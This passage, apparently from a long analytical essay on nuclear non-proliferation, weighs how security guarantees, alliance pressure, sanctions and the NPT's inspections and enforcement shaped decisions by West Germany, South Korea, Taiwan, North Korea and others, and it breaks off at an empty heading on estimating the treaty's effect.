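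The 2025 attacks heavily damaged the plants, but they also left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's nuclear material. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and inspectors left the country. They later returned to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but by November 2025 they had still not been able to verify the stock of highly enriched uranium.

Iran's intentions were disputed even before the bombing. American intelligence officials told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. The Israeli government said that Iran was moving towards a bomb and that waiting was too dangerous. Both could cite the same uranium stockpile as evidence, because a government would enrich to 60 per cent whether it wanted a weapon or only the option of one.

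The Iraqi precedent suggests that an attack can end this sort of ambiguity by convincing a government that only a finished bomb would protect it. Iran was also in a stronger technical position than Iraq was in 1981, because its engineers already knew how to build centrifuges. If Iran kept its enriched uranium, a small hidden plant would be enough to finish the work, and Kemp thinks a modest team can build such a plant without anyone noticing.

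## Security guarantees and pressure from protectors

Iran faced the attacks of 2025 without an ally that had promised to defend it. Most of the capable states on the 1963 list were better protected. Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany all had an American security guarantee, which is a promise by a stronger state to defend a weaker one, sometimes with nuclear weapons. Such a guarantee can discourage a weaker state from building a bomb in two ways that people often confuse. It makes a bomb less useful, because the protector's forces already serve the same purpose. It also gives the protector leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw the guarantee if the weaker state builds a bomb.

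### Protection and the threat to withdraw it

Suppose a government with no allies would value a bomb at 10 and a programme would cost it 6, so it builds the bomb. If an ally it trusts then promises to defend it, the bomb might be worth only 4, and the government stops. Suppose instead that the government only half trusts its ally, so the bomb is still worth 8. The ally warns that it will bring its troops home if a programme starts, and the government values that loss at 5. Added to the programme's cost, this makes 11, which is more than the bomb is worth, so the government again does without. The threat deters the government without reducing the bomb's value to it, so the government would go ahead if the ally stopped objecting or if it thought it could keep the work secret.

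Archives can sometimes show whether protection or pressure kept a government from building the bomb. If it was protection, the government's interest in the bomb should rise when the protector's troops leave and fall when they return, even if nobody makes a threat. If it was pressure, leaders should still want the bomb in private, stop working on it when threatened, and perhaps start again once the protector is no longer watching closely.

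Guarantees and pressure also depend on each other. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a protector may have to threaten an ally with abandonment, because an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that a promise will last. The protector must also assure the ally that protection will continue if it complies, since an ally that expects to lose its protector anyway has no reason to give in. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War as evidence that promises alone are not enough. Several of them had American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil at the time.

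Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that threatening to abandon an ally could make it want a bomb more, if it wants one because it fears abandonment. He thinks protectors are much better at keeping allies from becoming interested in nuclear weapons than at stopping them afterwards, and that threatening to cut off trade and technology is safer than threatening to withdraw troops.

### West Germany

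In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, though this did not stop the country from helping to make them elsewhere. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes the promise as a precondition for joining NATO, the American-led alliance, and for having an army again.

In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. Adenauer complained to the American Secretary of State that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he wrote that American troops would be gone from Germany in three or four years. His government then joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle stopped the project after he returned to power in France in 1958.

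American pressure had little to do with this. President Eisenhower had no objection to a West German bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Adenauer's interest in a bomb grew when he was alarmed by a rumour that the Americans were leaving, though they stayed. One would expect this if American protection had been holding his interest down.

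In September 1962, President Kennedy told the British defence minister that if the Germans began a nuclear weapons programme, the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe. In a memorandum of February 1963, he doubted that West Germany would keep Adenauer's promise. He also hoped to satisfy the Germans with the Multilateral Force, a proposed Atlantic fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries. NATO never created the fleet.

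Gerzhoy concludes that American threats and assurances together thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions. Lanoszka doubts that the threats were decisive. American presidents wanted troops in Germany to deter the Soviet Union, so a threat to remove them was hard to carry out. Economic pressure worked poorly too. West Germany agreed to buy American arms to offset the cost of the troops, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement it paid only $267 million of $1.14 billion.

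West Germany's eventual signing of the NPT also fits German domestic politics better than American pressure. West German conservatives feared that the treaty would leave their country "defenseless" against Moscow, in the National Security Archive's word. The conservative chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved it. A 1967 briefing paper for President Johnson attributed German objections to a reluctance to give up "access to atomic military power" permanently while the Soviet Union blocked reunification. Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat, became chancellor in October 1969, and his government signed the treaty a month later. By then, according to *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (2018), the Soviet government had made a West German signature a condition of its own ratification, so the pressure to sign came from Moscow as well as Washington.

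Gerzhoy's claim that a very strong guarantee did not remove German interest is well supported, but it is less clear what the threats stopped. Kennedy was speaking to a British minister when he talked about hauling out, so his remark is evidence of what he was prepared to do, not of what the Germans heard. In July 1962 the American embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to start a programme, only leaders who kept the possibility "at back of their minds". American analysts estimated in 1966 that West Germany could make enough fissile material for a bomb within two years, but the country never began a domestic weapons programme that a threat could have ended.

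### South Korea

South Korea did begin a nuclear weapons program. In 1970 President Richard Nixon decided, with very little consultation, to withdraw about 20,000 of the American soldiers stationed there, as part of a wider policy of asking Asian allies to do more of their own fighting. President Park Chung Hee set up the program in secret soon afterwards, and his government negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant.

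American officials worked out what Park was doing in late 1974, a few months after India's test had made them more alert. At first they only let South Korea know that the American loans and technology it was counting on for its nuclear power stations were in doubt. In December 1975 the American ambassador went further and asked whether South Korea was ready to risk its wider partnership with the United States, including on security. Early in 1976 Park's government, which had ratified the NPT in 1975, cancelled the French plant.

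Park remained interested in nuclear weapons after the defeat. He had said publicly in 1975 that South Korea would develop its own if it lost American nuclear protection. When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 with a plan to withdraw all American ground troops from the country, American officials again worried about a South Korean bomb. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend to South Korea the "nuclear umbrella policy" that Japan had. South Korea was already under the American umbrella and had American nuclear weapons on its territory. The suggestion exasperated the ambassador, but it shows that a formal guarantee can do little to reassure people who expect their protector's troops to leave.

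Carter suspended the troop withdrawal in 1979, and that October Park's intelligence chief assassinated Park. His successor, Chun Doo-hwan, cut back weapons research and secured Ronald Reagan's promise in 1981 that the troops would stay. Some scientists continued small experiments. In 2004 the South Korean government admitted to the IAEA that these scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982.

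Security guarantees and American pressure both affected South Korea's programme, at different times. The troop withdrawal made Park want a bomb, the threat to loans and reactors stopped the plan for a French plant, and the later decision to keep the remaining troops made it easier for his successor to stop pursuing one. Lanoszka warns against overstating the American success, because the programme was primitive and South Korea depended heavily on the United States for other things.

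### Taiwan

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme after China's first test in 1964. By the early 1970s it had a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's and was working on reprocessing. In 1976, after American intelligence and IAEA inspectors became suspicious, the United States demanded that Taiwan stop this work. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that it would, but American officials did not trust the promise, and in 1977 they made Taiwan dismantle equipment and temporarily shut down the reactor.

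Two years later the United States recognised the government in Beijing and announced the end of its defence treaty with Taiwan. If a guarantee had been restraining Taiwan, this was when it should have built a bomb. Scientists did resume secret work on reprocessing in the 1980s, but the deputy director of the nuclear institute, Chang Hsien-yi, was reporting to the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and the Reagan administration used his information to make Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

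Taiwan therefore shows the effect of threatened penalties much more clearly than South Korea does. It had less protection after 1979 and more reason to want a bomb, yet it gave in to American pressure twice. It still needed American weapons, as well as American fuel for the reactors that supplied a large part of its electricity. A bomb might also have provoked the Chinese attack it was supposed to prevent. But the American threats worked only because somebody was checking on Taiwan's program, and without Chang the second effort might have gone much further.

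### The Soviet Union's allies

Soviet leaders faced this problem less often. By Lanoszka's count, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe.

Eastern European governments did not necessarily trust Soviet protection more. Soviet troops kept many of them in power and had crushed a Hungarian revolt in 1956. The Soviet Union guarded its own warheads on their territory and usually took back their used reactor fuel. The exception was Romania, which did secret weapons work in the 1980s. Soviet troops had left Romania in 1958, and it often departed from Soviet foreign policy. China was also a Soviet ally when it started its programme, but it was too large for the Soviet Union to control. Soviet leaders withdrew their nuclear help in 1959 and 1960, and the Chinese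 went on to build the bomb without it.

### Willingness and opportunity

In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) try to explain cases like these with a single theory, in which a state builds a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity.

A state is willing to build a bomb only if the security it would add outweighs what a programme would cost, and for most states it never does. A bomb adds little for a state that faces no serious threat, has strong conventional forces, or has an ally that reliably protects everything it wants to defend.

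A state's opportunity to build a bomb depends on its enemies, because the work takes years and an enemy that notices can attack first. The enemy will do so if a war now would harm it less than living with a nuclear-armed rival later. A strong state is fairly safe because it could do serious damage in that war. A weak state needs the bomb more but is easier to attack, so it may give up its program without being attacked.

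An ally's protection reduces a state's wish for a bomb, but it also deters preventive attacks, which gives a weak state time to build one. An unreliable ally can therefore be worse for non-proliferation than either a reliable ally or none at all.

| Situation | Willing? | Has the opportunity? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious threat | No | Not decisive | No bomb | Brazil |
| Serious threat, strong, no protector | Yes | Yes | Bomb | Soviet Union |
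| Serious threat, weak, no protector | Yes | No | No bomb | Iraq |
| Serious threat, reliable protector | No | Not decisive | No bomb | Japan |
| Serious threat, weak, doubtful protector that tolerates the programme | Yes | Yes, while the protection lasts | Bomb | Pakistan |
| Serious threat, weak, protector that threatens to leave | Yes | No | No bomb | Taiwan |

Debs and Monteiro's theory combines demand, which is a state's willingness to build the bomb, with supply, which includes whether other states will give it the opportunity to finish. They argue that looking at either alone gives the wrong answer. Pakistan and Taiwan both wanted a bomb and both doubted the United States, but in the 1980s American officials needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, so they put less pressure on it than on Taiwan. A threat of attack or abandonment mostly makes building a bomb riskier,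 and does less to change how much a state wants one.

They also conclude that threats of abandonment should work on weak allies, which could not survive alone long enough to finish a bomb. A strong ally could carry on without its protector, so the protector has to offer it more troops, weapons or promises. They claim that no weak state without a powerful ally has ever acquired the bomb, and that no state has done so without seeing a serious threat.

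These are bold claims to rest on ten states that built the bomb, and some of the classifications are debatable. Debs and Monteiro explain North Korea's success partly by its ability to do great damage to South Korea with conventional weapons, so it counts as strong enough to deter an attack even though it is poor and isolated. They attribute South Korea's restraint to renewed American guarantees, while Miller treats it as a case of successful pressure. There is enough evidence of both guarantees and pressure in South Korea to support either explanation, so the case is a poor test of the theory.

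West Germany's interest in a bomb is hard to explain if a reliable security guarantee removes an ally's desire for one. Miller points out that the United States faced the same threat as West Germany, the only serious one West Germany had, and gave it perhaps the strongest commitment in American history. Defenders of the theory could reply that the guarantee was still not reliable enough, but they would need a measure of reliability that does not depend on what the ally did next. If any sign of interest in a bomb proves that a guarantee was unreliable, no case can count against the theory.

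### Counting guarantees

Statistical studies can cover more countries, though they are not much better at telling the mechanisms apart. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber compared how likely states with and without a guarantee were to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and added a case study of South Korea. They found that guarantees made proliferation less likely.

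In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Dan Reiter distinguished between kinds of security commitment. According to Debs and Monteiro, he found that American nuclear weapons on an ally's territory reduced proliferation but American troops had no effect. Lanoszka cites the same article for the view that troops do help. The disagreement matters because Lanoszka's own theory rests on troops. He thinks allies value them more than nuclear weapons because soldiers can fight and are harder to ignore.

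Other results are also mixed. Lanoszka describes one study that found an alliance with a major power made states less likely even to consider building the bomb, and another that found a nuclear-armed protector made little difference to whether a state had a programme. A later test of many possible causes found only a weak link between alliances and proliferation.

All of these studies face a selection effect, because the United States did not give guarantees at random. Some went to governments that were already content to rely on American forces, and crediting guarantees with restraint these governments would have shown anyway would make guarantees look more effective than they are. But many went to countries that had more reason than most to want a bomb because they faced the Soviet Union or China, which would make guarantees look less effective. As in Kroenig's study of nuclear assistance,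 it is hard to adjust statistically for how much a government wanted the bomb beforehand.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found little sign that the United States placed nuclear weapons abroad to prevent proliferation. Debs and Monteiro contrast this with Reiter's result, but the two are compatible, because weapons sent for another reason may still reassure the host country. If American officials did not choose host countries based on the countries' interest in the bomb, one source of bias is also a little smaller.

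A more basic problem, Lanoszka notes, is that a widely used dataset does not count West Germany, Italy and Japan as proliferators. Gerzhoy's reviewer makes the same complaint about the German case. If a country looked into building the bomb but is coded as never interested, it counts as a success for its guarantee. Even a perfect dataset would show only that protected states proliferated less, not whether this was because they felt safe or because they feared losing their protection.

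### Sanctions that seldom have to happen

Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work better than their poor record against states already building a bomb suggests, because the states most vulnerable to sanctions never start building one.

In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required the United States to cut aid to countries caught trading in certain nuclear technology. Once those threats were credible, he argues, governments that depended on American trade, aid or protection could see what they would lose by starting a weapons programme, and did not start one. The governments that went ahead had little to lose, and sanctions against them mostly failed. Counting only the sanctions that the United States imposed therefore understates the policy's effect, because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred.

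Miller tested this with data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. After American policy changed, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes. The same argument explains why West Germany was not deterred earlier. Miller suggests in his review of Gerzhoy that the Germans may not have expected harsh treatment, because the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

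Miller's argument is hard to test because a successful threat leaves little evidence. The NPT came into force in 1970, so governments had other reasons to stay out in the same years, and some may not have wanted a bomb. Lanoszka adds that the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming their neighbours, and he doubts that other governments learned much from it. Taiwan's second attempt also fits the argument poorly, since few places depended more on American goodwill. Miller's argument is still the best available explanation of why the later programmes were so often in isolated countries such as Libya and North Korea.

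### Britain, France and Ukraine

Two of America's closest allies built the bomb anyway. Britain's decision is the less puzzling, because its government made it in January 1947, two years before NATO existed. A 1946 American law had ended wartime nuclear cooperation, and British ministers did not want to depend on the United States for something so important. The Americans helped Britain once it had the bomb, and by the 1960s it relied on them for missiles. Lanoszka notes that it still needs American technical support.

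France was already in NATO when it decided to build nuclear weapons. Its leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and American pressure had humiliated them in 1956 by forcing France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis. De Gaulle also wanted a foreign policy that did not need American approval. Debs and Monteiro therefore say that the American guarantee covered only part of what France wanted. They add that a French bomb, unlike a German one, would not alarm the Soviet Union enough to make the United States fear a war, so American leaders tolerated it.

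Ukraine is now the most commonly cited case against giving up nuclear weapons. It inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads from the Soviet arsenal. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. None promised to fight for it, and American negotiators had deliberately offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees". Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

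Ukraine may not have been able to keep a working arsenal. It did not control the launch codes and had no facilities for making new fissile material. Replacing the controls and maintaining the warheads would have taken years, with both Russia and the United States opposed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons anyway, because it had no other way to defend itself against Russia and nobody else would guarantee its security. He was right that nobody would guarantee its security, but it is much less certain that Ukraine would have survived an attempt to keep the weapons.

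The lesson other governments draw from Russia's invasion of Ukraine may matter more than the counterfactual. The speaker in a lecture published by Brookings (2023) warned that the invasion might persuade non-nuclear states that they need the bomb. He thought Ukraine itself was unlikely to build one, because it would need new facilities and could lose the Western support it depends on.

### Doubts about American protection

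Many allies trust the United States less in 2026 than they did when he spoke. President Donald Trump has questioned whether it should defend allies that spend too little on their armed forces, and he has claimed Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally. Talk of national or European nuclear weapons has grown. By October 2026, no public evidence had emerged that South Korea, Poland, Germany or Japan had started a weapons programme.

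Public support for a bomb is strongest in South Korea, where the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found 76 per cent in favour in 2025. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might consider nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April he and President Joe Biden agreed on regular talks about American nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. This looks a lot like the bargain of the 1970s, with an ally raising the possibility of a bomb and getting more reassurance.

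South Koreans answering a poll about nuclear weapons do not have to weigh the loss of American troops, or of fuel for the reactors that supply about 30 per cent of their electricity. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in 2025, has opposed a South Korean bomb. His government has instead obtained American support for nuclear-powered submarines and for steps towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. Neither is a weapons programme, but enrichment or reprocessing would make one quicker.

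Polish leaders have mostly sought protection from other countries' nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should look at opportunities connected with nuclear weapons, and said he was talking to France about French protection. President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. Poland has no working power reactor and no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

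Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 but still has an enrichment plant for reactor fuel, which makes it more capable than Poland of building a bomb. It would also have to break more promises, because it repeated its renunciation of nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification. Shortly before he became chancellor in 2025, Friedrich Merz proposed talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection to add to the American guarantee. In January 2026 there were new public calls for Germany to have tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. A poll a few days later found that most Germans opposed a German bomb.

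Japan could build nuclear weapons fastest, since it already has enrichment and reprocessing technology and a large stock of plutonium. In December 2025 Japanese media quoted an unnamed official in the prime minister's office saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government responded that its policy against them had not changed. Japanese voters remain strongly opposed to them.

How serious this looks depends on what counts as pursuing the bomb. Lanoszka objects that datasets include Indonesia as a proliferator because of what its leaders said in the 1960s. If statements are enough, South Korea and Poland might already qualify as exploring the bomb, but none of the four has publicly committed money, staff or fissile material to building weapons.

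A full American withdrawal would remove much of the pressure as well as the protection, because the United States could no longer threaten to withdraw its troops and guarantee. A government seeking a bomb could still lose trade, fuel and its standing in the NPT. It would also have to get through the years before its first bomb was ready. Those years without an ally would be dangerous for Poland, which borders Russia and would be starting almost from nothing.

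## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

A Polish government that wanted a bomb would also have to break the NPT or leave it. So would nearly every other government, since 191 states have joined. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Squassoni (2021) writes in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* that most observers think the treaty played the pivotal part in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. Researchers who have studied how particular governments gave up the bomb are much less sure.

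### Who promises what

Ireland had been asking for a treaty of this kind since the 1950s, but Gibbons (2021) writes that the United States and the Soviet Union only began drafting one in the mid-1960s. The treaty they drafted divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India could join only by giving up its bombs.

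| Article | Applies to | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states; all exporters | Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material; exporters must require safeguards on what they sell them |
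| IV | All members | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy if they keep to Articles I and II; those able to help others should do so |
| VI | All members | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament |
| X | All members | May leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put their supreme interests at risk |

The two classes made unequal promises. The IAEA can check whether Japan is keeping to Articles II and III, but Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. Argentine critics called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Governments still disagree about how much the imbalance matters. According to Scheinman (2021), some expect new arms control agreements to affect other states' decisions about the bomb, and others doubt it.

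Under Article X, each member decides for itself whether events are serious enough to justify leaving. It must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it does not need their permission. The same article gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

A government without nuclear weapons may be keeping these promises because of the treaty, or it may never have wanted to break them. The treaty could restrain a government in several ways, and each should produce a different kind of evidence.

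### Confidence in the neighbours

Two rivals may both prefer that neither has a bomb, but each may start building one because it expects the other to. If both promise to abstain and let inspectors check, each has less reason to want a bomb. Governments that think this way will probably wait for their rivals before joining, and reconsider if a rival cheats or leaves.

The Soviet Union would not ratify the treaty until West Germany had signed, and Egypt delayed ratifying until 1981, largely because Israel had not joined. At the 1995 conference that extended the treaty, more than a hundred governments explained what they gained from it, including fewer regional arms races and more confidence in the intentions of possible enemies. Potter, who attended as an adviser to Kyrgyzstan's delegation, found their speeches unusually sincere (*The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, 2010).

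Governments have shown less sign of reconsidering. Japan and South Korea both stayed in the treaty after North Korea left and tested a bomb, though American protection may explain that. Potter also ran a project in which specialists assessed 13 countries, including Egypt, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. They mostly doubted that a single new nuclear state would be enough to make others follow, even if that state were Iran.

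Kaplow (2014) argues that where each member's restraint hinges on the others', compliance should depend on the treaty's track record. He found strong support for this in data on violations. His result could still be consistent with Potter's if governments care more about how often members generally get away with cheating than about what one neighbour does.

Rivals can also reassure each other without the NPT. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Argentina did not join the treaty until 1995, and Brazil until 1998.

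### Inspection and the Additional Protocol

If inspection deters cheating, governments should seldom divert material from plants that inspectors visit, and those that cheat should do it elsewhere. That is roughly what has happened. The IAEA has never concluded that a state diverted plutonium from a safeguarded power reactor to make a bomb, according to an essay by Mark Hibbs in Squassoni's collection. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds that no country has made nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards.

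The CSIS claim is accurate, but it makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because war rather than inspection stopped Iraq. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and received inspectors regularly. Under the safeguards of the time, the inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and had little practical means of looking for anything else. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, scientists worked on enrichment close to buildings that the inspectors visited. The IAEA learned the extent of this work only after the 1991 war.

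In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol to close gaps in its inspections. A country that adopts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. It must also let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloth and send the samples to a laboratory that can detect minute traces of enriched uranium. These powers let them look for a hidden programme as well as count the material in a declared one.

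A contributor to *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a Brookings collection, credits the Additional Protocol with making inspections under the 2015 Iran agreement much more effective. But the protocol is voluntary. Roughly 140 states have brought it into force, and Iran applied it without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021. Some exporters want to sell nuclear technology only to countries that accept the protocol. Potter reports that Egypt and South Africa, among others, believe such conditions restrict their rights under Article IV.

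### Access to civilian technology

If access to reactors persuades governments to join the treaty and stay in it, members should get more help than outsiders. The prospect of such access has swayed individual governments, including Kazakhstan's. Its leaders inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and were in no hurry to give them up, but they were receptive when American officials told them that Kazakhstan's nuclear energy programme depended on doing so.

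More broadly, giving up nuclear weapons has not reliably earned states better access to civilian nuclear technology. Fuhrmann found that states that had legally committed themselves not to build the bomb were less likely than others to receive such technology. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which let India import reactors while keeping its weapons. Officials from several countries that had joined the NPT fairly recently told Potter in private that their governments would have hesitated to join if they had foreseen the exemption.

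The nuclear technology that the treaty promises its members can also help a government build a bomb. Potter cites a 2007 study by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, who found that members were only slightly less likely than other states to have weapons programmes. They concluded that the treaty's help in spreading this technology offsets its restraining effect.

### Grounds for punishment

A broken treaty obligation gives other governments a legal reason to impose penalties. If this matters, we would expect them to punish a member that builds a bomb more severely than a non-member that does the same. The Security Council condemned India and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty, after their tests in 1998, but it did not impose sanctions. It did impose sanctions on North Korea, which had joined, after its first test in 2006. This difference suggests that membership mattered, but North Korea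 also had fewer friends and more enemies, which may also explain the harsher response.

Members are not all treated the same, either. After South Korea admitted its plutonium experiments in 2004, the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. Two years later it referred Iran. Iran's undeclared work was much more extensive, but South Korea was also an American ally. Kaplow (2015) notes that states nearly always decide for themselves whether to punish a violator. He argues that they judge whether penalties are likely to change a violator's behaviour by looking at which other non-proliferation agreements it has joined.

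The treaty therefore makes punishment easier to justify but does not require anyone to impose it. When the threat of punishment is credible, it discourages states from seeking nuclear weapons by worsening the consequences of doing so.

### Help for opponents of the bomb at home

The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that the treaty can strengthen people inside a country who oppose nuclear weapons. A diplomat who opposes building a bomb can tell her prime minister that it would be illegal, and the offices that handle inspections gain staff and budgets that depend on the country staying in the treaty. If Sagan is right, these people should use the treaty in internal debates and sometimes win because of it.

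Maria Rost Rublee found something like this in Japan and Egypt, where she says treaty commitments "grew legs". The specialists in Potter's project saw a similar indirect effect in Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, but found the treaty less central in Australia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Yugoslavia. Etel Solingen, who studied some of the same countries as Rublee, gives economic interests more weight than the treaty. This indirect effect can only help where officials can disagree with their leader, which they could not do in Iraq.

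### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. It was supposed to accept safeguards within 18 months but did so only in 1992. IAEA inspectors then found that its declaration did not match their samples, which suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

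American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. Participants in the reactor project judged that these posed less risk of proliferation than the graphite reactor they would replace, according to the collection Squassoni edited.

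The agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly pursuing enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no action. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

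Inspection worked reasonably well in North Korea, where inspectors caught the false declaration within months of getting access. Punishment did not work, because China opposed sanctions over North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty and a war would have exposed Seoul to artillery fire. The North Korean government also had no domestic opponents whom the treaty could help. It kept its plutonium programme frozen for eight years, but under a separate deal in which the United States offered it things the NPT did not.

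Article X made it easier for North Korea to leave the treaty by letting it keep what it had learned and built as a member. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

### Superpower enforcement

A less flattering account of the NPT treats it as a cartel, a group of sellers who agree to limit supply and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. In this account, the states that already had nuclear weapons made the treaty to keep them to themselves and forced the others to do without. The Soviet Union's part in bringing North Korea into the treaty supports this view.

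Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine this account with the idea of a bargain. In their model, most states join willingly because they would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers, even if they have to go without nuclear weapons themselves. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is practical only because there are so few. The superpowers also have to act together, since neither wants to restrain its own friends while the other lets its friends build bombs.

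Coercing a few states can therefore reduce demand in the rest. A government that expects the superpowers to stop its rival from getting a bomb has less need for its own. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa, which had not joined the NPT, seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The United States and other Western governments pressured South Africa, and no test took place.

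Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found support for the theory's predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced proliferation. Historians have questioned their account of why the superpowers began to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman think it was because France and China had become difficult allies once they had the bomb. In a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Leopoldo Nuti replies that Soviet leaders worried mainly about West Germany. He thinks American leaders became willing to cooperate once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, because allies' nuclear weapons had become too dangerous.

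Enforcement was also uneven. India, Israel and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons. Julia Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further against Israel, South Africa and Pakistan if they had been less useful to it. Two superpowers built the system, and she also asks what happens to it when only one is left, or when China has to take part.

*A subtle call to greatness* argues that non-proliferation policy became stronger after the Cold War because states that refused to join the treaty could no longer escape pressure by turning to the other superpower. More worryingly, Petrovics (2026) writes that nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has broken down in recent years, although she thinks it is still in the interest of all three.

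### Choices made before joining

Some researchers doubt that the treaty did much to restrain states. When it came into force in 1970, Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany had been candidates for the bomb for most of a decade without building one. Canada ratified the treaty in 1969 and Sweden in 1970, but Italy and West Germany waited until 1975 and Japan until 1976. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons. Argentina and Brazil had also ended their suspected weapons work by the time they joined.

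States that joined the treaty early often had little to give up. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when states joined between 1968 and 2000. They found that countries in safe regions joined relatively quickly, as did countries that would have found a bomb hard to build or afford. Countries with more to lose by renouncing the bomb took longer. The treaty had 57 members at the end of 1970, but that number would have overstated how much it was restraining them.

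Jacques Hymans concludes that the treaty has apparently succeeded mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He argues that if the treaty had been the main restraint, many more states would have built the bomb before it existed. Solingen similarly finds that most of the nine states she studied chose to remain non-nuclear before they ratified. Her argument is convincing for Japan but less so for South Korea and Taiwan, which she also cites. Both ratified while trying to get the means to make a bomb, and gave up only under American pressure.

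A treaty can matter even to a state that has already decided against nuclear weapons, because a later government may want them. That government would still be subject to inspections, and expelling the inspectors would alert everyone who might want to stop the programme. A treaty can also influence a decision before it comes into force, since a government that expects to sign may see little point in starting a programme. The dates therefore show that many capable states did not need the treaty to restrain them in 1970, but not that they would have kept to their decision for another fifty years without it.

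### Estimating the treaty's effect

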